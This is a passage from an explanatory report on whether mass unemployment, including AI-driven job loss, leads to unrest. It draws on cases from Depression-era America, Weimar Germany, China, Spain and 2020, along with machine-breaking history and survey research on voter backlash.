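Laid-off workers could receive a living allowance for up to three years, and the number of city residents on a minimum-income scheme rose from under 3 million in 1999 to over 20 million in 2002. Payments were often late or incomplete, but many workers had been able to buy their flats cheaply, and many of those laid off were middle-aged and could retire early. The economy was also growing by around 8% a year, so laid-off workers' children could often find jobs on the coast, even if their parents never returned to factory work.

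China used repression and relief together during an economic boom, so this case can't show which of them kept the government in power. It does show that unrest can increase severalfold without threatening a regime if protesters stay divided and security forces stay loyal.

### Spain after 2008

Spanish unemployment rose from about 8% in 2007 to 27% in early 2013, when more than six million people were looking for work. Among people under 25 who had or wanted a job, over 55% were unemployed. Because many young people were still studying, the unemployed made up about a fifth of everyone in that age group.

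Spain's experience during the crisis suggests that unemployment does not lead directly to armed conflict. The country already had an armed group, ETA, which had fought for Basque independence for decades. ETA announced a permanent end to its armed campaign in October 2011 and did not resume it, despite the worst labour market in modern Spanish history. However, police pressure and falling support had already weakened ETA, and unemployment was lower in the Basque Country than in most of Spain.

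Spaniards protested in other ways. In May 2011 crowds occupied city squares to demand "real democracy", and the governing Socialists lost power in that November's election. In the 2015 election, Podemos, a left-wing party founded in January 2014, won about 21% of the vote with its allies, and Ciudadanos, a centrist party, won 14%. The two main parties' combined share fell to 51%, from 84% in 2008. Ada Colau, who had led an anti-eviction campaign much like Detroit's, became mayor of Barcelona.

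Families in Spain absorbed much of the hardship. Contributory unemployment benefits lasted no more than two years, so families had to support many people whom the state no longer did. Nearly four in five Spaniards aged 16 to 29 lived with their parents, and some households relied on a grandparent's pension. People also left the country, and its population fell for several years, largely because earlier immigrants went home or moved to other countries.

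The government responded by cutting spending and tightening control of protests. A 2015 law allowed fines of up to €30,000 for serious disturbances outside parliament. The cuts angered people, as cuts had in Germany, but the main new parties wanted to win elections rather than abolish them.

### The layoffs of 2020

Covid-19 came closest to causing a labour shock almost everywhere at once. American unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April, after employers cut more than 20 million jobs. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. The package sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits until the end of July. With that supplement, most eligible workers received more in benefits than they had lost in wages. Poverty fell that year on a measure that counts government aid. Britain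 instead paid 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for nearly nine million workers whose employers kept them on.

At least 15 million Americans joined protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020, according to polls at the time. The largest protests took place while unemployed people were still receiving an extra $600 a week in benefits, so replacing people's income did not prevent unrest over a different grievance. Being out of work may have given some people more time to protest, but the protests were not mainly about layoffs.

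The attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 was a case of political instability, but its immediate cause was a false claim that the election had been stolen, and unemployment had already fallen below 7%. This is a reason not to judge the effect of layoffs simply by whether a country is peaceful.

Circumstances in 2020 also helped income support work. Most people blamed a virus rather than their employer, expected to return to work, and were under orders to stay at home. Governments could borrow cheaply for what looked like a short emergency. The relief shows that a rich state can replace the incomes of tens of millions of people within weeks, but it doesn't show that voters would agree to pay for this for ten years.

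### What separates the cases

The level of unemployment does not explain which democracies survive. At least a quarter of the labor force was unemployed in the United States in 1933 and in Spain in 2013, and both countries remained democracies.

| Case | Unemployment at its worst | Income support | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1933 | A quarter to a third of workers | Little federal relief, then the New Deal | New president, same system |
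| Germany, 1932 | 5.6 million people | Cut as unemployment rose | End of democracy |
| China, around 2002 | Roughly a tenth of city workers or more | Allowances and a basic income guarantee | Many protests, same regime |
| Spain, 2013 | 27% | Benefits for up to two years, then mostly family help | New parties, same system |
| United States, 2020 | Nearly 15% | More than lost wages for most claimants | Protests and a contested election, neither mainly about jobs |

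Cuts to income support may matter more than how generous it is. Unemployed people received more from the state in Germany than in Hoover's America, so generosity doesn't explain the two countries' different outcomes. But Germans had gained unemployment insurance in 1927 and lost much of it within five years, and people tend to resent losing something more than never having had it.

The cases differ most in what discontented people could do with a vote. American and Spanish voters could punish their government without voting for parties that rejected democracy. In Germany, the parties best placed to gain from anger wanted to end the republic, which was only 14 years old when it fell. Chinese workers could not vote their government out, so the state relied on payments and prison sentences to contain unrest.

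An older population may have helped keep Spain stable, since its median age was above 40, but the United States was much younger during the Depression and also avoided a revolution. Emigration and help from family clearly reduced hardship in Marienthal and Spain. It is harder to tell whether they prevented political collapse, because no one can observe what would have happened without them.

Five countries or periods are too few to reliably rank at least six plausible explanations. The choice of cases also affects the conclusion, since writers pick Spain to reassure people and Germany to alarm them. Historians have studied Germany so closely because it ended so badly, while thousands of factory closures that caused no political upheaval have gone unstudied.

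Some governments did fall amid mass job losses, but in Indonesia and Argentina unemployment was one part of a wider financial collapse that also harmed people who still had jobs. Indonesia's President Suharto resigned in May 1998, after more than 30 years in power. The Asian financial crisis had destroyed jobs and pushed up prices, and soldiers or police had shot four students dead. Argentina's President Fernando de la Rúa resigned in December 2001 amid riots in which dozens of people died. Unemployment was about 18%, but the government had also frozen bank deposits, which gave the middle class a reason to join the protests. Congress then chose a successor, so democracy survived.

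Governments also try to avoid the layoffs most likely to bring them down. China kept many loss-making state firms open and spread the closures over years. The mass layoffs that can be studied are therefore partly those that rulers thought they could survive. Governments could lose that choice with AI if private companies decide how quickly to replace workers.

### How a lasting AI shock would differ

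The people who lost their jobs in these cases could usually expect their prospects to improve, because they could find work abroad or on the booming coast, or because the pandemic would end. Even the trade shock that later changed voting in parts of the United States did not affect most of the country's jobs. If AI permanently replaced office workers across rich countries, an unemployed accountant in Madrid would gain little by moving to Berlin.

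Family help would also become less reliable. Suppose each partner in a couple has a 20% chance of losing their job. Both would lose their jobs in 4% of couples if the risks were independent, but in 20% if the partners did such similar work that AI replaced either both of them or neither. In early 2013, about 1.9 million Spanish households, roughly a tenth of the total, had members in the labour force but none in work. Pensions would still protect some families, since they don't depend on having a job.

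Lasting job losses from AI could make protest movements stronger than they were in the Depression. American councils of the unemployed kept losing their best organisers to new jobs, but that wouldn't happen if there were no jobs for them to take. People might also stop blaming themselves if most of their former colleagues were unemployed too, and AI companies would make a much clearer target than a worldwide slump. This is conjecture, but it follows from the reasons Rosenzweig, and Piven and Cloward, give for the weakness of earlier movements.

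Growth elsewhere is harder to judge. China's boom created jobs, whereas AI might raise output without employing many more people. But higher output would also give governments more to tax. Paying $30,000 a year to 15 million Americans, the number Goldman Sachs thinks AI could displace over a decade, would cost $450 billion a year, or about 1.5% of GDP, even if none of them found another job. At 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's range, the cost would be about $1 trillion, or a little over 3%. Lost income tax would add to both figures. A rich country could afford either sum, so the greater danger may be that a government will cut benefits it could afford, as Brüning did.

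Other reasons for calm would apply even if job losses from AI were widespread and lasting. Rich countries would still have older populations and no guerrilla armies. Voters could still replace their leaders, unless those leaders changed the rules first. And nothing in the Marienthal study suggests that unemployed people's resignation to their situation depends on why their jobs disappeared.

Even ambitious people may become passive after losing their jobs. One man in the village had studied, worked his way up and felt sure that someone of his ability would never stay unemployed. In his first year without work, he sent 130 applications and received no replies. By the time the psychologists met him, he was spending half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. He hoped everything would collapse, but he hardly left the house.

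## Did workers who attacked machines change the course of technology?

English workers attacked machines long before the Luddites did. Silk weavers in London rioted against new machinery in 1675, and in 1767 a mob took apart the first spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. The attackers were often selective. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) recounts that a crowd around Blackburn in 1779 destroyed every jenny with more than 24 spindles but spared the smaller ones. These attacks are the clearest historical case of workers trying to stop a technology by force, so they offer some evidence on whether unrest could stop AI.

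### What the Luddites broke

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, a probably fictional apprentice said to have smashed a knitting frame. Their campaign began in Nottinghamshire in early 1811, when war had closed export markets and a bad harvest had raised food prices. The county's framework knitters made stockings on hand-operated frames, which most of them rented. They objected mainly to a new use of existing machines. Some hosiers (the merchants who employed them) had started using wide frames to make flat cloth, which workers then cut and sewed into cheap stockings. These "cut-ups" took little skill to make, so hosiers could pay less for them.

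The knitters wanted stockings to be properly made, at the old rates of pay. They first disabled the offending frames by removing some wires, which did no lasting damage (Randall, 2006, *'Engines of Mischief'*). When the hosiers would not compromise, the knitters began smashing frames, but they also kept negotiating. Many hosiers agreed to the old prices in March 1811, and the agreement seems to have held over the summer, but it collapsed in the autumn as trade worsened. By February 1812 the Luddites had destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames.

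In Yorkshire, new shearing frames threatened to eliminate a trade. They did the work of croppers, highly skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears. From February 1812, armed bands with blackened faces broke into small workshops at night. By early April, most small employers had either dismantled their frames or lost them to the attacks.

The large mills were much harder to attack. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there every night. The defenders drove off a large Luddite force on 12 April, and two of the attackers died of their wounds. Later that month, Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. In Lancashire and Cheshire, crowds of up to 3,000 attacked factories that wove cotton on steam-powered looms, and burned down a factory with about 170 of these looms.

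The government responded with troops and harsher punishment. By May 1812 it had nearly 13,000 troops in the three regions, or perhaps 35,000 including local militia. Wellington had begun his campaign against the French in Spain and Portugal with fewer than 10,000. Frame-breaking was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, but in February 1812 ministers introduced a bill to make it punishable by death, and Parliament passed it within weeks. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that the bill would backfire because his informants would not give evidence that could get a man hanged. Courts hanged more than 30 Luddites in 1812 and 1813, though not all of them for breaking machines. Smaller waves of frame-breaking continued until early 1817.

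### The Swing riots

Farm labourers rose up against threshing machines in 1830. They had traditionally spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, which provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August labourers in Kent began destroying the machines, and the unrest spread across 45 counties under the name of a mythical leader, Captain Swing. Rioters set fire to farms, confronted local officials and attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. Judges passed 252 death sentences, but the authorities carried out only 19.

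Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them. Farmers selling or letting a farm often listed its machine, and manufacturers named their customers. They found more locations in official surveys of farming. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of parishes without one.

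That comparison doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Or parishes with machines may have had other problems that made labourers angry. Caprettini and Voth addressed both possibilities by comparing parishes with different soils. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. They also had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although they had been no calmer before then and had similar occupations, population density and spending on the poor.

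Caprettini and Voth estimated that one extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, using only the differences in the number of machines that soil could explain. The simple correlation gives about 0.4. The higher figure is probably too high, because newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those (11%) had appeared in the advertisements. If the researchers found about one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean roughly 0.7 per actual machine. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines, which would be wrong if, for example, the poor harvest of 1830 hurt wheat-growing parishes most.

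The machines were less strongly linked to riots where labourers had other ways to earn a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep. These are simple correlations, but they agree with the evidence from India that another source of income reduces violence.

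### How long the machines stayed away

Horn and Randall describe delays that ranged from a few months to a generation.

| Machine and place | Attacks | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spinning, Leicester | 1787 | Apparently delayed for a generation |
| Gig mills, which raised the nap on cloth, in the West Country | 1799–1802 | Did not return until after 1815 |
| Shearing frames, Yorkshire | 1812 | Small workshops gave them up for a time, but large mills kept them |
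| Power looms, Lancashire and Cheshire | 1812 | One factory burned down and another stopped using its looms |
| Threshing machines, southern England | 1830–32 | Did not return in similar numbers to most of the region for at least a generation |

The croppers' success did not last. In February 1817 they petitioned the House of Commons for limits on machinery. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, gives their figures in *HC Deb 11 February 1817 vol 35 cc321-4*. Yorkshire had five gig mills in 1806 and 72 by 1817, while the number of machine-driven shears rose from about 100 pairs to 1,462. Of the 3,378 croppers they counted, 1,170 had no work and only 763 had full-time work. The petitioners had reason to exaggerate, and the machines might have spread even faster without the attacks, but Luddism clearly did not save the trade.

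Successful resistance could also drive an industry elsewhere, changing where people used a machine more than whether they used it. Workers in the West Country kept gig mills out for more than a decade, but Yorkshire was meanwhile overtaking the region as a centre of the woollen trade. James Hargreaves, the inventor of the spinning jenny, moved to Nottinghamshire after mobs in Lancashire destroyed his machines.

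The case of threshing machines is the best evidence that violence can delay a technology across a large area. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology both slowed for decades in areas where riots had occurred. The published article does not include this result, so the result deserves less weight than the finding that machines caused riots. It is also unclear how much of the delay came from fear of violence. Labour was cheap in southern England, and until 1846 the Corn Laws used tariffs to protect farmers from foreign grain, so going back to hand threshing may not have cost farmers much.

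### From riots to the Reform Act

The Swing riots may also have helped change how Britain chose its government. The Reform Act of 1832 redistributed seats in Parliament and gave more middle-class men the vote. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots that took place between the 1830 and 1831 elections within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They found that seeing the violence firsthand led voters to support pro-reform politicians. Voters may have feared a revolution, as the title suggests, though some may instead have sympathised with the labourers.

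Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), a later study of the Commons vote on reform in March 1831, found that rural violence had no influence on how members voted. Urban violence had some influence, and peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform played an important role. If both studies are right, the Swing riots helped reform by influencing the voters who lived near them.

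The rioters gained little from the reform they helped bring about. Farm labourers still could not vote, and in 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief harsher. Unrest over AI could similarly lead to major political changes that neither help displaced workers nor affect how AI is developed.

### Strikes that produced new machines

Strikes could have the opposite effect to machine-breaking, by prompting employers to pay to develop new machines. The economic historian Kristine Bruland argued this in 1982, and *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) builds on her work. The best-known case is the self-acting mule, which automated much of the work of spinning cotton. When skilled spinners went on strike in 1824, factory owners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to develop it, and he patented it in 1825. Mill owners still needed some skilled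 men to run it, but it created lower-paid jobs and pushed down wages for spinners who worked the older mules by hand.

Similarly, William Fairbairn wrote that when his boilermakers went on strike in 1837, he tried to reason with them, failed, and decided to replace them with a riveting machine. Another writer claimed that a strike in 1833 led to the invention of a wool-combing machine that had made the strikers' trade obsolete. He exaggerated the machine's effect, since people still combed wool by hand in the 1840s. Much of this testimony comes from employers and their allies, who wanted workers to believe that they would lose their jobs if they went on strike.

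Aurich and Dittmar tested whether the pattern was general by comparing more than 500 reports of strikes in The Times between 1790 and 1849 with the number of patents in each industry. Each additional report was associated with a 1.2% increase in patents across all industries and a 2.3% increase in textiles. In textiles, each report was associated with a further 7.6% increase after Parliament legalised trade unions in 1824. Inventors also turned towards tasks done by workers who had not been in unions.

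Aurich and Dittmar accounted for wages and output, since a booming industry might have had both more strikes and more inventions, and the results hardly changed. Patents increased when strikes occurred, not before, which makes it less likely that workers were striking against the inventions. However, the study is still a preliminary draft, and it found no link between strikes and the most important 5% of textile patents. Strikes may have led employers to finance useful improvements more often than major breakthroughs.

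These findings are compatible with the delays that rioters achieved, because an attack on a machine makes it riskier to own, while a strike gives employers a reason to rely less on people. The historian Joel Mokyr observes that employers wanted machines partly because they were more dependable than workers, even when they were no cheaper. AI could appeal to employers for the same reason. A strike at a call centre might save jobs if it led to an agreement limiting AI use, but without one it could lead the owner to automate sooner.

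### Why Britain protected machines

Rulers had often taken the workers' side. Elizabeth I is said to have refused a patent for the stocking frame because she feared it would ruin hand knitters, and Francis I of Austria banned new factories in Vienna in 1802. In the same period as Francis's ban, British governments sided against the workers. According to Mokyr, this was mainly because Parliament held power and represented property owners, who had much to gain from new industries and little to lose.

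Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, gives more weight to competition between countries. In his account, rulers blocked machines as long as they feared their own subjects more than their foreign rivals. As trade grew, merchants gained political influence, and falling behind other countries became the greater danger. Competition between regions had a similar effect. *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791*, a proclamation by the cloth merchants of Leeds, notes that manufacturers had ordered many new cloth-dressing machines in Lancashire, Wiltshire and other counties as well as in Yorkshire.

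The Commons debate on the croppers' petition fits Frey's account well. Lord Lascelles, who presented it, had told the croppers that Parliament probably couldn't help them, given the state of the wool trade in other countries. The croppers had expected this reply, and argued that machines did not make cloth cheaper and would not increase sales abroad. Henry Brougham, a reformer who sympathised with them, still called any check on machinery impolitic and impracticable, but he objected to the laws that stopped the croppers from emigrating to find work.

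Foreign competition can't be the whole explanation, because France faced it too. Before the revolution the French state also wholeheartedly supported mechanisation, but it had less control over events. In Saint-Étienne in the 1780s, metalworkers drove out two Belgians who had brought a faster way to forge gun barrels, and the town council took the workers' side. Attacks on machines became part of the revolution of 1789. Horn argues that fear of "the threat from below" discouraged French manufacturers from mechanising, while their British rivals could count on soldiers and judges to protect them. He says Mokyr is wrong to treat the resistance as a lost cause, since defeating it took a great deal of repression.

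These accounts suggest that a government protects a disruptive technology when it expects to gain from it and is strong enough to contain the unrest. Even Britain did not always protect machines. In November 1830 some magistrates in Norfolk, who had to live among the rioters, urged farmers to give up their threshing machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary in London, told magistrates not to give way.

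### Threshing machines and frontier AI

A translator who loses work to AI has no target comparable to the threshing machines that farm labourers broke in 1830. A labourer could walk to the machine that now did his winter work, and its owner was a neighbour who would go on living there. Breaking the machine could restore the farm's winter jobs, at least for a season. The translator's former clients use an AI model over the internet, and the computers that run it may be in another country. If someone wrecked one data centre, copies of the model would still run elsewhere.

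The companies that build frontier AI are more like the large Yorkshire mills than the scattered workshops. Soldiers could guard a mill like Rawfolds but not hundreds of workshops. AI companies can afford security for their largest sites, and a government that saw AI as vital to its economy or defence would probably help. But frontier AI is also easier to regulate because so few companies build it. To limit the use of wide frames in 1812, the government would have had to monitor 25,000 frames in workshops and cottages, whereas a modern government could inspect a handful of companies.

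The history of threshing is also much more about deployment than development. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, so the rioters of 1830 could only affect how many farmers used it. Fear of unrest could reduce revenue enough to slow AI development only if a large share of customers stopped using AI. Customers with foreign competitors would be more reluctant to stop than the farmers were, because the Corn Laws protected farmers from imports.

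Most people in rich countries whose jobs AI threatens also have the vote, which the machine-breakers lacked. The croppers could petition Parliament but had little influence over who sat in it, and most farm labourers could not vote until 1884.

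## Do people who lose work to automation turn against the technology?

Voters who have lost work to automation in recent decades have mostly turned against governing parties, trade and immigrants, and rarely against the machines. What people blame determines what they ask for. Suppose new software eliminates a woman's job at a furniture factory. She may vote for tariffs if she blames Chinese imports, or for a stricter border if she blames immigrants. Either vote could help bring down a government without restricting AI.

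### Chinese imports and American elections

The best evidence on how job losses change votes concerns trade. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American towns that made competing goods lost factories. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) tested whether politics changed most in the places whose industries faced the most Chinese competition. Imports can also rise for domestic reasons, such as a housing boom that increases demand for furniture, so the study counted only the part of the increase in imports that came from China's growing ability to export.

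Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by 14.6 percentage points more in a heavily exposed area (one with more exposure than three-quarters of the country) than in a lightly exposed one (one with more exposure than only a quarter). About half of that gain came from a lower chance of electing a moderate Democrat.

The effect on votes was much smaller. In presidential elections, the Republican share rose by an extra 0.9 points between 2000 and 2008 and by about one point between 2000 and 2016, and both estimates are only marginally significant. The effect on seats could be larger because Republicans gained most in competitive districts, where a few votes can change the winner. The affected places also moved in different directions. Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a white majority, while liberal Democrats gained in the others,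 though these results for smaller groups are less certain.

In this case, the backlash did affect the policy that people blamed. Autor and colleagues cite research by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, who found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to support protectionist trade bills, in both safe Democratic and safe Republican districts. But President Donald Trump imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods only in 2018, 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and years after the boom in Chinese exports had ended. A backlash that took that long to change AI policy would probably come too late to affect how companies develop the technology.

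### Robots and the radical right

Industrial robots have also changed how people vote. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor measure of their exposure to automation, because a welder who lost his job to a robot and now drives a van would appear unaffected. The researchers therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have held before robots spread. To measure exposure, they combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for their views on immigration and exposure to globalisation.

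In the United States, Frey and two colleagues found that Trump did better in 2016 in areas that had adopted more robots. They calculated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. Autor and colleagues calculated that he would have lost the same three states if the growth in Chinese imports had been half as large. Both could be right. He won each state by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes from either cause could have changed the result.

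Radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration, and few of them propose to restrict robots. Their voters may be blaming immigration for problems that automation causes. In the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, workers whose occupations were at higher risk of computerisation in 2016 were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration. This held even when comparing people with similar schooling, party loyalties and attitudes to other ethnic groups. It was also true of teachers, waiters and others whose jobs face hardly any competition from imports, so such competition is unlikely to explain their opposition to trade. But the workers at risk had not necessarily lost their jobs, and a correlation can't prove that fear of automation caused their views.

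### Why voters blame foreigners

Automation was almost absent from American politics in 2016. When the same survey asked people to name the country's most important problem, only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate to acknowledge the issue, and her website mentioned it six times during the election.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, argue that offshoring has strong political effects because a recognisable group of outsiders gains from it. Mexican workers get the jobs when a company moves a factory to Mexico, but no comparable group appears to gain when a company installs robots, even though its shareholders do. Politicians can also offer simple remedies for trade and immigration, such as a tariff or a wall, but it is harder to persuade people who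 enjoy cheaper goods to oppose more efficient machines. Many Americans also think it is fair for a firm to automate.

Income support might not prevent this kind of backlash. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asks why automation has helped right-wing parties that often oppose more generous welfare, even in countries that already compensate people who fall behind. One possible answer is that workers also lose status and purpose, which benefits don't replace. In a Google DeepMind-supported survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, a fifth of workers said they would keep their jobs even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. People may overstate their attachment to work in surveys, but the share was similar among low and high earners. Displaced workers could therefore prefer a party that promises to restore respect for their trade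 over one that promises them money.

### Experiments that warn people about automation

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether people blame foreigners only because they don't know about automation. Raising awareness of automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for preparing workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after Zhang presented evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs.

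In March 2024, Anil Menon and Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three read that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and the fourth received no date. Even the nearer dates barely changed support for retraining or a basic income, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing work, perhaps because they found that date more believable than one two years away.

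General warnings about job loss may have little effect because people think the warnings apply to somebody else. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of Americans and Germans considered digital technology a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects.

Other experiments did change policy views. In one, described in Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), fear of automation led workers to want higher taxes and more redistribution. They also planned to join a union to protect their jobs, and were less inclined to learn new skills or change occupation. Unions could restrict how employers use AI, but taxes and redistribution would mostly compensate people for its effects. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between compensating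 workers and preventing technological change. People in jobs at greater risk of automation did not want more of either, according to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Technological risk and policy preferences*. One explanation is that no politician had connected their problems to technology.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what would happen if politicians did make that connection. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most participants read a statement by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The politician either promised new jobs from AI and automation, warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, or did some of both.

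In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. But it did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced statements made them about three points less willing. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. The petition link appeared at the end of the survey, which probably discouraged some of them from signing. Two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on policy views among the 2,991 people who took a second survey.

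Across the whole sample, reading any of the statements moved people away from the more extreme petitions. But the statements increased polarisation among the people AI threatens most, namely workers with high exposure to AI and people who were neither working nor studying. A campaign against AI might therefore leave most voters unmoved while dividing or energising a minority.

Nobody lost a job in these experiments. Reading a paragraph about automation has a much weaker effect than being laid off, and there are signs that personal experience matters. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment that showed workers a video of an AI model doing the main task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In another American experiment, people who had lost jobs to robots or foreign competition were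 more likely than others to support nationalist policies, but this difference disappeared once they knew the cause of the job losses. That result conflicts with Zhang's, possibly because people who have lost a job care more about why it happened.

Using AI can also make people like it more. In an experiment with 1,041 participants, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) had British adults use generative AI. Using it made people more positive about the technology and did not make them feel more at risk, though it increased their support for progressive social policy. Many office workers will use AI for years before it threatens their jobs, if it ever does, so familiarity could delay a backlash.

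### Beliefs that go with support for restrictions

People who expect AI to replace workers are more likely to favour robot taxes, but they are also more likely to favour limits on immigration. Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues found this when they surveyed 6,000 Americans and Canadians using scenarios in which AI or offshoring changed the economy, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*. Participants fell into two broad groups. "Substituters" expect AI to replace workers and make the economy worse. "Complementers" expect it to improve workers' skills, create jobs and raise wages, and they prefer retraining, education and social insurance.

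This finding suggests that people can be angry at both AI and foreigners. A substituter who correctly sees the technology as a threat may still vote for the candidate with the toughest immigration policy, especially if no candidate proposes a tax on robots. The most popular response overall was retraining, which would not change how AI is developed or deployed. More regulatory oversight came second and a stronger safety net third.

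More Americans have since told pollsters that they are interested in controlling AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. In Magistro's survey, by contrast, substituters tended to be conservative. The party difference over speed may have more to do with Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, than with beliefs about jobs.

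About eight in ten adults said that protecting American workers should be a high priority in government AI policy, and supporters of the two parties largely agreed. But the question didn't specify how, so people who wanted tariffs, retraining or a ban on AI could all have given the same answer. In a separate 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 17% expected AI to benefit the country over the next decade.

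People under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI than people aged 60 or over, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). This fits the evidence that AI has mostly affected people at the start of their careers. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, American women were less likely than men to expect AI to benefit the country. If opposition to AI grows mainly through elections, women may matter at least as much as the young men whom writers on unrest usually focus on.

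Workers who worry about AI can also feel resigned to it. A 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own, and that he had no way to control it.

### Distrust of democracy

People who lose work may turn against the political system without turning against AI. *A (Working) Class of Their Own* (Lewis, 2010) summarises research by Duha Tore Altindag and Naci Mocan on more than 130,000 people in 69 countries. People who had been unemployed were more likely to consider democracy ineffective. In Europe, the discontent came from those who had been out of work for more than a year. Wealthier and better-educated people were less likely to hold this view whether or not they had a job, which is mildly reassuring if AI mostly displaces graduates.

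Expecting to lose work may have a similar effect. Jacobs found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political system was "rigged". The association was strongest among those who valued their work for purpose, company or status. People who already distrust the system may be more pessimistic about AI, so the survey can't show which belief came first. Earlier research on AI and democratic legitimacy found that distrust can make people less willing to take part in politics, which would make organised pressure on AI companies less likely.

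### Whether AI will get the blame

AI could attract more blame than earlier automation did. Amodei has become famous for predicting that AI would put half of a country's junior staff out of work, and no robot manufacturer became famous for a similar prediction. Employers now name AI when they announce layoffs, and a few well-known companies and billionaires visibly profit from it. Baccini and colleagues argue that earlier automation lacked a recognisable group of winners, and these companies and billionaires could become one. A January 2026 poll by the Institute for Family Studies (2026) found that Americans disliked both AI and AI companies, and were willing to vote against candidates over the issue. The institute campaigns on AI law, so its poll is weaker evidence than one from a neutral organisation.

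Hall, the political scientist who studied trade votes, thinks the backlash against AI has not begun. In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), he distinguishes anxiety from backlash, which he defines as concrete demands for punitive policies. AI did not rank among Americans' top 20 issues in a January poll, and state bills on AI and work mostly dealt with narrow matters, such as staff monitoring and hiring software. Hall predicts that this will change if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI.

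He admits that the threshold is arbitrary, but recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A two-point rise before the 2028 election could therefore lose the Republicans two points, enough to have cost Trump the 2024 election. From November's rate of 4.0%, a two-point rise would mean about 3.4 million more unemployed people. Many more would react, because voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. For example, a nurse with a secure job may change her vote because her son can't find a first job.

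Hall expects voters to be angrier than in an ordinary recession, because they would be shut out of a growing economy. He thinks they would demand bans on AI in particular industries, a right for workers to veto automation, and much heavier taxes than AI companies have proposed. He also thinks the companies' offers, such as a public wealth fund and a 32-hour week, would not satisfy them, because Americans have usually won new social protections through political conflict.

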